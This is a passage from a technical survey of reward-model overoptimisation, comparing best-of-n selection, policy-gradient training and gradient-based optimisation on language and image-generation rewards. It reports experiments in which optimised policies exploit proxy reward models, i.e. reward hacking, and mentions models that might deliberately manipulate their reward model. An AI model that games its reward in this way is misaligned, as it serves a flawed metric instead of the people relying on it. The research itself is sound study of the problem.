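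The score-function policy in the illustration learned from the true function, so the result does not show that the score-function estimator is safer with a bad reward model. The comparison also favoured the pathwise method, because Voelcker and colleagues chose a step size at which pathwise gradients through the true function worked reliably. The score-function estimator became more reliable with smaller steps, but needed more computation.

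Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, a method for making image generators faster, argue that policy gradients are less prone to exploiting a reward. Pathwise training follows the reward's input gradient exactly in every sample, while policy-gradient training follows it only on average and after the policy's randomness has smoothed it. The two-number model supports the argument for short runs and noisy estimates, but not for long runs without a KL penalty, because smoothing a linear reward does not change its slope. Tighkhorshid and colleagues also found that policy-gradient training exploited their reward if it continued for too long.

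### Random noise and chosen noise

Gradients have another advantage over sampling in high dimensions, even when a policy varies equally in every direction. In d dimensions, a random step typically advances along the slope by only 1/√d of its length, so it must be about √d times as long as a step along the slope to change the score by the same amount. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so the random step must be about 887 times as long.

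Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard prove this relation for classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). If r is the length of the smallest change that makes a linear classifier change its answer, random noise has to be about r√d long. The result also holds approximately for other classifiers if the boundary between their classes is flat enough. They also show that a search that can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions needs a change of about r√(d/m). With access to only 1% of the dimensions, the search needs a change about ten times as long as the smallest one, which is still far shorter than random noise has to be.

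Experiments on image classifiers show the same gap. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. A gradient-based attack fooled the typical network on 90% of test pictures. For each vulnerable picture, they tried 2,000 random changes, up to a given multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. Random changes fooled the typical network on 0.17% of these pictures when they were up to twice that length, 2.6% at up to five times, and 41% at up to ten times. On the larger pictures of ImageNet, random changes up to ten times as long fooled two standard networks on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable pictures.

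These successes are still more common than they would be if the boundary were flat. With a flat boundary and the shortest possible attack, 2,000 random changes of up to ten times the attack's length would fool a CIFAR-10 network on fewer than one picture in 10,000. So either the boundaries curve, the attacks were longer than necessary, or both.

The same geometry makes selection move slowly along the slope, even when the policy's samples vary in that direction. If a policy adds random noise of length 1 to a picture, equally in all directions, best-of-n moves along the slope on average, by the covariance rule. But for a 512 by 512 picture, the best of 1,000 such changes advances only 3.24/887, or about 0.004, in that direction, whereas a step of length 1 along the input gradient advances by 1.

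### What the Gaussian model leaves out

The model assumes that the proxy reward is linear, but real reward models curve, and curvature can help or harm. Suppose a fine ripple in v makes the proxy reward u + v + 0.01 sin(1000v). The local slope in v varies between −9 and 11. Gradient ascent with small steps stops at the nearest peak, less than 0.007 from where it started, and never reaches the harmful region. The ripple averages out over the policy's samples, so policy-gradient training still follows an average slope of 1 and can go further than gradient ascent.

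Best-of-n and KL-penalised training move the same way in the linear model, but upward curvature in the proxy reward can make them move differently by breaking the protection that the KL penalty gives. Suppose the proxy reward is u + cv². Moving the mean of v then raises both the reward and the penalty in proportion to the square of the distance. With β at 0.31, the penalty outweighs the added reward as long as c is below about 1,540. Above that, a small accidental shift in v grows instead of shrinking, and the penalised objective has no maximum. A term of this size adds only about 0.15 to the average score on ordinary outputs. Best-of-1,000 remains safe, because fewer than one search in 1,000 includes a draw with v beyond 0.05 in either direction.

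Training also changed the means of u and v independently, whereas in a real policy network each weight affects many features of the output at once. If the only adjustable weight moves u by 1 whenever it moves v by 0.01, policy gradients and pathwise gradients can both move the output only in that proportion. Raising u by 3.24 then raises v by 0.032, and the gold reward is 3.23. Input gradients change the output directly, so this restriction does not affect them. How much protection the restriction gives depends on the generator, and Li and colleagues' noisy pictures show that it can fail.

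Text fits the model least well, because it has no continuous v to adjust. As *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes, the score-function estimator works for both discrete and continuous variables. Pathwise gradients need a continuous approximation of the discrete choice. But the covariance rule has an exact counterpart for text. As the KL penalty's weight β falls, the average of any feature of the optimal policy's answers, such as their length, changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the proxy reward.

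In the Gaussian model with a linear reward, the covariance stays the same however far the policy moves. For text it can change enormously. An exploit that appears in one answer in a million has almost no variance. Once it appears in half of all answers, its variance is about 250,000 times as large, and weakening the penalty raises its share that many times as fast. This is why a KL penalty's protection against a rare exploit fails so suddenly. With a linear proxy reward, this sudden failure cannot happen for v.

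## Overoptimisation curves of best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling and policy-gradient training against the same reward models and tracked the gold reward as optimisation continued. The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, but at very different KL divergences.

### The 2022 experiment

The prompts covered a broad range of written instructions. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. In each pair of answers, the one the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which barely beat chance.

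*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used PPO for reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in the main runs. The formula for best-of-n was chosen to fit results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, well. The formula for reinforcement learning was not tested on results obtained after it was chosen. The only check was whether a fit to the early part of a curve extrapolated to the rest.

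They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues use the square root because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy. The formulas for the gold reward R are

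best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the reward model. A larger α means a larger gain, and a larger β means that the gain turns into a loss sooner.

The gold reward R peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β ln d − β = 0, so R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a value of βe^(α/β − 1).

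The example in the table uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n, and α = 0.25 and β = 0.08 for reinforcement learning. These coefficients are illustrative, not fitted.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 6.25 | 0.63 (peak) | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 70 | out of reach | 0.67 (peak) |
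| 150 | out of reach | 0.61 |

Best-of-n needs about 1,400 draws to reach its peak here. It would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain, so nobody would see that part of the curve. Reinforcement learning can get far past its peak if training continues.

A small error in the fitted coefficients can shift the predicted peak for reinforcement learning by a factor of two, because the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If β were an eighth smaller for both methods, the reinforcement-learning peak would move from 70 to 171 nats, and the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 8.2.

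The reinforcement-learning formula also cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite there, but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse.

Larger proxies did better with both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all proxy sizes and only β fell as the proxies grew, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and reduced the decline. The researchers interpret β as mostly the extremal effect, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward as the regressional effect. They based this on the fitted curves and did not measure either effect separately.

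The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Because only two sizes were compared, this is weak evidence that policy size generally has little effect on overoptimisation.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh data could help. Suppose developers split the same total d into k equal rounds of reinforcement learning and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward is βd ln k higher than after a single round. In the example above, four rounds would add 0.93 at the original peak, more than the gain from a single round. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail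 when the rounds become too short.

### What the early slope measures

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a curve of the same shape as the best-of-n formula. It gives the gold reward of the ideal KL-penalised policy at small KL divergences:

R ≈ A d + B d²

where A is √2 times the covariance of the proxy and gold rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward. If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, A is simply √2 times the correlation between the two rewards. A correlation of 0.35 gives a slope of about 0.5, as in the best-of-n example.

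B depends on how good the outputs with extreme proxy scores are, with a correction for skewed scores. B can be negative, as in the best-of-n formula, or positive. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore have different curves.

To test this, Choi and colleagues used items that several people had rated, including summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B on 30% of the items and predicted the curve on the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. But they checked the predictions only up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 is already at about 0.19. The derivation explains why a curve might start this way, but it cannot explain a peak at several nats. Choi and colleagues also say that a negative B does not predict an eventual decline.

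### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

For best-of-n, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues found that in PPO without a KL penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Increasing the divergence from 5 to 10 nats therefore requires raising n from about 400 to about 60,000 in best-of-n, but only about 41% more training steps in PPO.

That explains why PPO reaches high KL divergences so easily, but not why it gets less gold reward from each nat. An identity for KL divergence, the chain rule, helps here. For any prompt, the divergence has two parts:

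KL = (change in the distribution of scores) + (average change among outputs with the same score)

Each part is a KL divergence. Best-of-n cannot favour one output over another with the same score, so its second part is zero. The second part is also zero for the ideal KL-penalised policy, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally scored outputs by the same factor. PPO can also change features of the text that don't affect the reward model's score, because its weight updates affect many features at once and its gradient estimates are noisy.

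If the initial policy opens half of its answers with "Certainly", and the reward model gives the same score with or without it, training that makes every answer open that way adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the initial policy without increasing the reward. Twenty independent changes of this kind would add 13.9 nats, which is more than the total KL divergence of best-of-60,000.

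Gao and colleagues give a similar reason for rejecting KL divergence as a measure for comparing optimisers. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a very small but well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. They still found KL divergence useful for a single optimiser, since it gave smooth curves and consistent peaks.

KL divergence can miss some changes in a policy, such as changes in answer length. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports large differences in answer length between trained policies, which their estimated KL divergences did not reflect. Part of the problem may be estimation error, because researchers have to infer a trained policy's divergence from a limited number of samples.

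Later experiments have confirmed that trained policies use KL divergence inefficiently. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared best-of-n with up to 10,000 draws, PPO and GRPO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. They also calculated the highest average reward that any policy could achieve at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit at every divergence tested, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even though the researchers searched extensively for good training settings and reported the best run.

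The limit itself is not exactly a square-root curve. With a KL penalty of weight w, the optimal policy raises the average reward by

w × [ KL(π, π₀) + KL(π₀, π) ]

If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the gain is σ√(2 KL), the square-root law. For other distributions, the gain can deviate from this law. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this result as a correction to earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues. Their result concerns the reward that the policy optimises, so it doesn't test the formulas for gold reward.

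The inefficiency seems to come from the training procedure rather than from the goal of a high reward at a low KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified class of language models, that best-of-n approaches the ideal solution for that goal. Choi and colleagues also trained a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a policy-gradient estimate. It achieved about half of the ideal gain at the same KL divergence. This suggests that the inefficiency is not specific to PPO and GRPO, although they used only three random seeds and scored the results with another reward model.

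### Gold reward plotted against proxy reward

Best-of-n and PPO can also be compared by proxy reward, which both methods maximise. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods' curves looked much more alike. However, PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward early in training, so it needed a higher proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n. Later, PPO peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did.

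The chain rule above helps to interpret this plot. Best-of-n changes only how often each proxy score occurs, whereas reinforcement learning can also change the mix of outputs at each score. If reinforcement learning never changed that mix, the two methods would produce nearly the same curve, apart from the effect of how widely the scores spread around their average.

On this reading, PPO's early outputs were worse than the initial policy's outputs with similar proxy scores, but its best later outputs were better. Gao and colleagues do not explain the higher peak. One possibility is that training can combine good features that the initial policy rarely produces together, whereas best-of-n needs a single sample that already has them all.

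Human judgements give some support to the view that the two curves are similar. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policy was further from the initial policy in KL divergence. The paper mentions this result but does not publish the underlying figures.

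The finding that PPO peaks higher has less support. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured only the reward being optimised, and other researchers have mostly plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The result may also depend on PPO's settings, which Gao and colleagues mostly left at their defaults.

### A KL penalty that works like early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, a penalty increased the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The penalty affected the gold reward only by making training settle at a lower divergence, much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

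By the chain-rule argument above, a penalty discourages changes that earn no proxy reward, so it should produce more proxy reward per nat, as it did. But the gold reward improves only if the saved divergence goes into changes of real value, and it may go into exploiting the proxy's errors instead. The penalty therefore doesn't necessarily keep the policy on good outputs.

The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's clipping also keeps each update close to the previous policy, which slows the growth of KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. The researchers observed less overoptimisation with this implicit restraint than with an explicit penalty and did not know why.

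Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that a KL penalty could prevent the decline, but at a cost. With a single reward model trained on comparisons of which 25% were wrong, it took a weight of 0.2, and the final gold reward was then considerably lower. This fits the comparison with early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline can also stop the policy before its peak. (When they combined several reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough.)

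### Which findings later experiments reproduced

Coste and colleagues came closest to repeating the original 2022 comparison. They used openly available models: a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion, trained on human preferences. They trained with PPO for 3,000 steps and ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. More training data and larger reward models improved the gold reward, much as they had in the original.

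PPO clearly overoptimised. With best-of-n, the decline was hard to see unless 25% of the labels were corrupted. This doesn't contradict the 2022 formula, because with clean labels the peak may lie beyond 8.4 nats. But a developer who tests a reward model only with practical values of n may see no decline and then encounter one during training.

The two methods also failed differently. With a single reward model, best-of-n sometimes chose answers that were poor or contained invented facts. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, for example, it named the right one but added unrequested information about a direct flight from San Francisco. PPO's poor answers were very long and repetitive. The researchers present these as a brief look at a few samples, so the examples don't show how often each failure occurs.

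Most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs stayed below 150 on their KL axis, but these values may be inaccurate. The formula they give averages half the square of ln(π/π₀), which approximates KL divergence only when the two policies are close. If that logarithm were 17 for every answer, the true divergence would be 17 nats, but the formula would give 144.5. It would be much more accurate if it were applied to each token separately and the results were added up. Coste and colleagues note that the KL scales for best-of-n and PPO differ, partly because of how they calculated the divergence.

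*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced one of the 2022 findings, the rise and fall of gold reward under PPO, with another family of models. It used a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion, and did not test best-of-n.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the curves depend on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 prompts they drew 8,192 answers, then compared best-of-n with the ideal KL-penalised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the same answers. With both methods, the highest gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by only about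 40%.

Both methods in this experiment drew on the same 8,192 answers, so neither could produce anything new. Their close match therefore does not show that real reinforcement learning would match best-of-n, and the researchers name policy training as a next step. Together with the results of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, however, the match suggests that the two curves of 2022 differ because of how PPO changes a policy, rather than because the ideal curve for maximising a reward under a KL penalty differs from that of best-of-n.

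Gold reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward. Its scores are all wrong, but best-of-n still picks the best answer. Khalaf and colleagues also list an immediate decline among the possible shapes of the curve. The best-of-n formula cannot describe this, because with a positive α it always starts with a gain.

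Different reinforcement learning algorithms also need not follow the same curve. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that handle pictures and text on a deliberately exploitable reward, using three policy-gradient algorithms. GRPO was the most consistent, with a reward-hacking rate of 48–53% across model sizes. RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, reached high rewards fastest in the 2-billion-parameter model and was more vulnerable than GRPO at every size. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, was about as vulnerable as RLOO in the small model but had the lowest rate, 45.5%, in the 8-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes GRPO's stability to its scaling of rewards within each group, which weakens extreme scores. The coefficients that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO may therefore not carry over to other algorithms.

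### Does test accuracy predict the curve?

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data. Their results supported this only weakly, and later results count against it. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Best-of-n did not overoptimise the model with the highest loss, but it did overoptimise some of those with lower losses.

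*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a larger discrepancy in creative writing. Its reward models were language models that picked the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained on the direct judges' preferences reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

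In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Elo ratings summarise the results of many pairwise comparisons. When the same judge had no special training, the policy peaked lower but ended higher, at 542. Judges taken partway through training could also produce better policies than the more accurate final versions.

This does not refute the narrow form of the original hypothesis. The reasoning and direct judges differed in training method as well as format, whereas Gao and colleagues varied only the size and data of one kind of reward model. Raychev and colleagues also used an online version of DPO, with new pairs of answers from the current policy at each step. They did not test best-of-n. Still, a developer who chooses between reward models by their accuracy on a fixed test set may pick the one that produces a worse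 policy.

### How good is the gold standard?

The gold rewards in these curves all come from models, except for the human ratings that Choi and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues list using a gold model as the main limitation of their work. They also warn that a proxy and a gold model may make many of the same mistakes, in which case the curves would understate how far real quality falls.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, best-of-n selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it selected a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. Curves for single prompts are much more erratic than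 averages over many prompts.

The researchers saw visually similar curves in a second setting, WebGPT, where a model answers questions using web searches. They advise caution in extrapolating to more capable models. None of the models in the experiment could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and the researchers expect that the formulas could break down for a model that can.

### An axis that could include input gradients

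Neither formula can describe gradient ascent on the inputs, because this search produces individual outputs rather than a new policy. If a result were treated as a policy that always gives that one output, its KL divergence from the initial policy would be −ln π₀(y) for text, or about 345 nats for gibberish that the initial policy writes once in 10¹⁵⁰ draws. For a picture with continuous pixel values, it would be infinite. One could instead imagine a policy that gives the optimised output only some of the time, but its divergence would depend on how often one chose to include that output.

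All three searches can be compared at equal proxy reward, because every output has a proxy score. Gao and colleagues suggest something similar for Decision Transformers, which can be prompted for an output with a particular score. Researchers could measure the gold reward that such a model achieves for each proxy score requested. For gradient ascent, they could record both rewards every few steps and compare the gold reward with that of best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same proxy reward. Stopping gradient ascent at the proxy reward of best-of-1,000, as in the Gaussian model, allows this kind of comparison.

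The comparison is meaningful only for a single reward model, since another may use a different scale. It also doesn't measure effort, so researchers would need to report the number of reward-model evaluations separately. A gold reward model may be unreliable on the noise or broken text that gradient ascent produces, because its training data contained nothing similar. People would have to judge the quality of those outputs.

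## Image generators: the same reward maximised by selection, reinforcement learning and gradients

Image generators allow a more direct comparison of optimisers than language models do, because pixel values vary continuously and pathwise gradients therefore work without the approximation that text requires.

### From random noise to a scored picture

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in about 50 steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current array and removes part of it. Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of the experiments below, works on a compressed version of the picture with 16,384 numbers, which a decoder expands to 512 by 512 pixels. With some samplers, the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture, while others add fresh noise at every step. In both cases, the picture x is a function of the noise z, written x = M(z), and its score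 is r(M(z)).

For best-of-n, each draw is a new set of noise. Policy-gradient training needs to know how probable each sample was. No simple formula gives the probability of a whole picture, but when the sampler adds noise, each step is a draw from a normal distribution, and its probability is easy to compute. The estimated gradient is the average of

(R − b) Σ ∇ln π(x_{t−1} | x_t)

where x_t is the array with t steps left, the sum runs over all steps, R is the final picture's reward and b is the baseline. A single number therefore has to guide every step.

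If the reward is differentiable, the optimiser can also use a pathwise gradient. Fine-tuning uses the gradient of the reward r(M(z)) with respect to the generator's weights. Noise optimisation uses the gradient with respect to the noise z, so it leaves the generator unchanged but has to repeat the search for every image. None of the experiments in this section applies gradient ascent directly to the pixels. Where they use pathwise gradients, these pass through a generator, which restricts the search.

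### Fast fine-tuning and loss of variety

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pathwise gradients, a method they called DRaFT. They compared DRaFT with policy gradients on one reward and with best-of-16 selection and noise optimisation on another, so they did not compare all four methods on the same reward.

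The reward in the comparison with policy gradients was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network on top of CLIP that rates pictures from 1 to 10. Each of the 45 prompts named a common animal. DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method, reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster.

The pictures improved at first, but eventually the fine-tuned models produced very similar high-scoring pictures every time. A reward model that scores each picture separately cannot penalise this, because a thousand copies of a good picture score as well as a thousand different good ones. Best-of-n is less exposed to this collapse, since it can make no picture more than n times as likely. The collapse still happened when Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of units in the aesthetic predictor. Adding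 a reward for differences between pictures increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score.

The other comparison used HPSv2, a later version of the reward model HPS. Unmodified Stable Diffusion averaged 0.270. The result of pathwise fine-tuning depended on how many denoising steps the gradient passed through:

| Denoising steps in the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
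| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |

A variant that averages the last-step gradient over several noisy copies of the picture reached 0.354, a higher score than any other method, including best-of-16 and noise optimisation. Gradients through more steps are closer to the true gradient but can become extremely large, which makes training difficult. Gradients through more than 30 steps were also almost at right angles to the last-step gradient. Two pathwise methods can therefore push the same generator in nearly unrelated directions while maximising the same reward.

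The methods use extra computation at different times. Best-of-16 generates 16 pictures for each one it returns, and noise optimisation with 20 gradient steps made generation about 60 times slower. The larger DRaFT training runs took around eight hours on 16 specialised chips, but afterwards generating each picture took the same amount of computation as before.

Clark and colleagues also fine-tuned on PickScore and tested on HPSv2, to see how much of the improvement carried over to another reward model. The HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Some of the other four fifths may not be exploitation, because the two reward models give high scores to different styles. The shared fifth may not be a real improvement either, since both reward models started from the same version of CLIP and may share some errors.

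When a fine-tuned model did overfit, shrinking all the learned weight changes by a constant factor preserved more of the other reward than early stopping or a KL penalty. However, the KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, so the comparison did not test a penalty on the whole process.

### What gradients find when they pass through a generator

In one experiment, Clark and colleagues used an image classifier as the reward and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that the classifier would label its pictures of a mouse, for example, as a cat. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, which showed that the classifier relied too heavily on texture. As in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, searching through a generative model exposed an error people can understand.

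The generator gives only partial protection. Fine-tuning with CLIP similarity as the reward made pictures match their captions more closely by that measure, but the pictures deteriorated after many training steps. Long training with a reward for pictures that are hard to compress produced strong fine-grained texture and an octopus with more than eight arms.

One variant of DRaFT computed the reward's gradient for one image and reused it for slightly altered versions to save computation. Training became unstable, possibly because the gradient can change quickly between similar images, making the reused gradient wrong for the altered versions.

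Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, found a related problem when they treated the aesthetic predictor as a black box and estimated its slope from scores alone. Adding random noise to the pixels and recording how the score changed worked poorly. They attribute this to the predictor's being usable only on real images. It worked much better to change z slightly, generate new pictures and average

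(change in score) × (change in picture)

All the scored pictures then came from the generator. For small changes, this average equals the covariance matrix of the changes times the reward's slope, as in the covariance rule for best-of-n, although Tang and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the slope itself. Directions in which the generator hardly varies therefore contribute little, which may partly explain why the estimate worked.

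### Four searches on the same aesthetic reward

Tang and colleagues also compare selection, policy gradients and both kinds of pathwise gradient with the same reward and the same generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). AlignProp is another pathwise fine-tuning method.

| Search | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.37 | 0.278 | 2 seconds per picture |
| Best-of-n | 6.53 | 0.298 | 10 minutes per picture |
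| Policy gradients (DDPO) | 7.18 | 0.287 | about 56 hours of training |
| Noise optimisation, shorter | 7.20 | 0.303 | 3 minutes per picture |
| Noise optimisation, longer | 8.59 | 0.324 | about 5 minutes per picture |
| Pathwise fine-tuning (AlignProp) | 8.94 | 0.330 | about 12 hours of training |

By a rough calculation, the gradient methods reached scores far beyond the range of ordinary sampling. At two seconds per picture, best-of-n can draw about 300 pictures in ten minutes. If scores were normally distributed, the best of 300 would be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-n's gain of 1.16 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. A score of 8.59 would then be 8 standard deviations above the mean, which about one draw in 10¹⁵ would reach. The real tail may be heavier or lighter, but best-of-n could not reach that score with any practical n.

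These numbers are all proxy rewards, so they measure how effective each search is, not how good the pictures are. They also depend on how long each method ran. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an aesthetic score of 5.62 for DDPO after 12 hours of training, compared with the 7.18 above.

### When a higher score means a worse picture

Zhai and colleagues optimised pictures of the same 45 animals for the aesthetic score. To compare quality, they asked GPT-4o to choose between each optimised picture and one from unmodified Stable Diffusion. They also measured CLIPScore, which indicates how well a picture matches its prompt. Their own method, MIRA, is a form of noise optimisation with a penalty, explained below.

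| Search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Preferred to the unoptimised picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| Policy gradients (DDPO) | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| Noise optimisation | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

(A second table in the paper puts best-of-50 at 6.04.)

Noise optimisation achieved by far the highest aesthetic score, but GPT-4o preferred its pictures less often than unoptimised ones. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", noise optimisation produced a high-scoring picture that did not show a fly. One would expect this ordering if stronger searches exploit a reward model more. However, with 45 prompts, 42% and 56% are 19 and 25 pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid overly vivid, sharpened or stylised pictures, which optimising these rewards typically produces.

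The ordering did not hold for every reward. When the goal was a bright picture, GPT-4o chose pictures from noise optimisation and best-of-50 over the unoptimised picture equally often, about 76% of the time, and pictures from DDPO 80% of the time. GPT-4o was meant to favour brighter pictures as long as they still matched the prompt, so a method that pushed brightness further also got credit for it.

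A study with 100 volunteers gave clearer evidence against ordinary noise optimisation, whose pictures lost to MIRA's in 80% of comparisons. The volunteers did not compare either method with best-of-n, so the study does not show which of the three searches works best.

### How optimised noise leaves the usual range

Tang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which noise optimisation can go wrong. The reward model may have a shortcut that gives high scores to flawed pictures which still look like the generator's usual ones, or the search may move outside the range of pictures the generator normally produces. They illustrate the second with a small diffusion model trained to place points on a ring around the origin, with radii between 0.8 and 1.2. The reward was highest at the point (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every point had left the ring.

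In one experiment with Stable Diffusion, the prompt was "black duck" and the reward was brightness. After 50 steps, the duck was white. A white duck is far from what the generator would normally produce for that prompt, but it is still a natural image.

The noise itself is part of the cause. A random array of 16,384 normally distributed numbers almost always has a length between 126 and 130. An array of zeros has the highest probability density, but random draws almost never come near it. The generator learned from ordinary random noise, so it may perform poorly on unusual arrays. To keep z ordinary, Tang and colleagues divided it into pairs of numbers and tested whether the pairs averaged about zero, had the right variance and were uncorrelated. They repeated the tests with the numbers in different random orders and subtracted a penalty from the reward if the result was improbable.

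With the penalty, pictures of the black animals matched their prompts better at the same brightness. When the reward was the aesthetic score, the penalty also stopped the HPSv2 score and PickScore from falling as the aesthetic score rose. The aesthetic score rose about as quickly as it did without the penalty.

In these experiments, noise optimisation adjusts the starting noise and the fresh noise at all 50 steps, about 836,000 numbers in total, which is more than the picture's 786,432 pixel values. Each picture still has to pass through the compressed version with 16,384 numbers, so the search cannot reach every possible array of pixels. Even so, adjusting all the noise raised the reward much faster than adjusting only the starting noise.

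### Similar noise, different pictures

Zhai and colleagues argue that keeping the noise ordinary is not enough, because tiny changes in the starting noise can lead to visibly different pictures. They support this with a simplified generator in which each step multiplies a number by θ and adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. After many steps, with θ greater than 1, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting values z₁ and z₂ is approximately

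(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

If the starting values differ by 0.1 and σ is 1, the divergence is 0.015 nats for θ = 2 but 50 nats for θ = 100. No single limit on the change in noise can therefore guarantee similar outputs for every generator. For any given generator of this kind, however, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting values approach each other, so a tight enough limit would work. How tight it would have to be for Stable Diffusion must be found by experiment.

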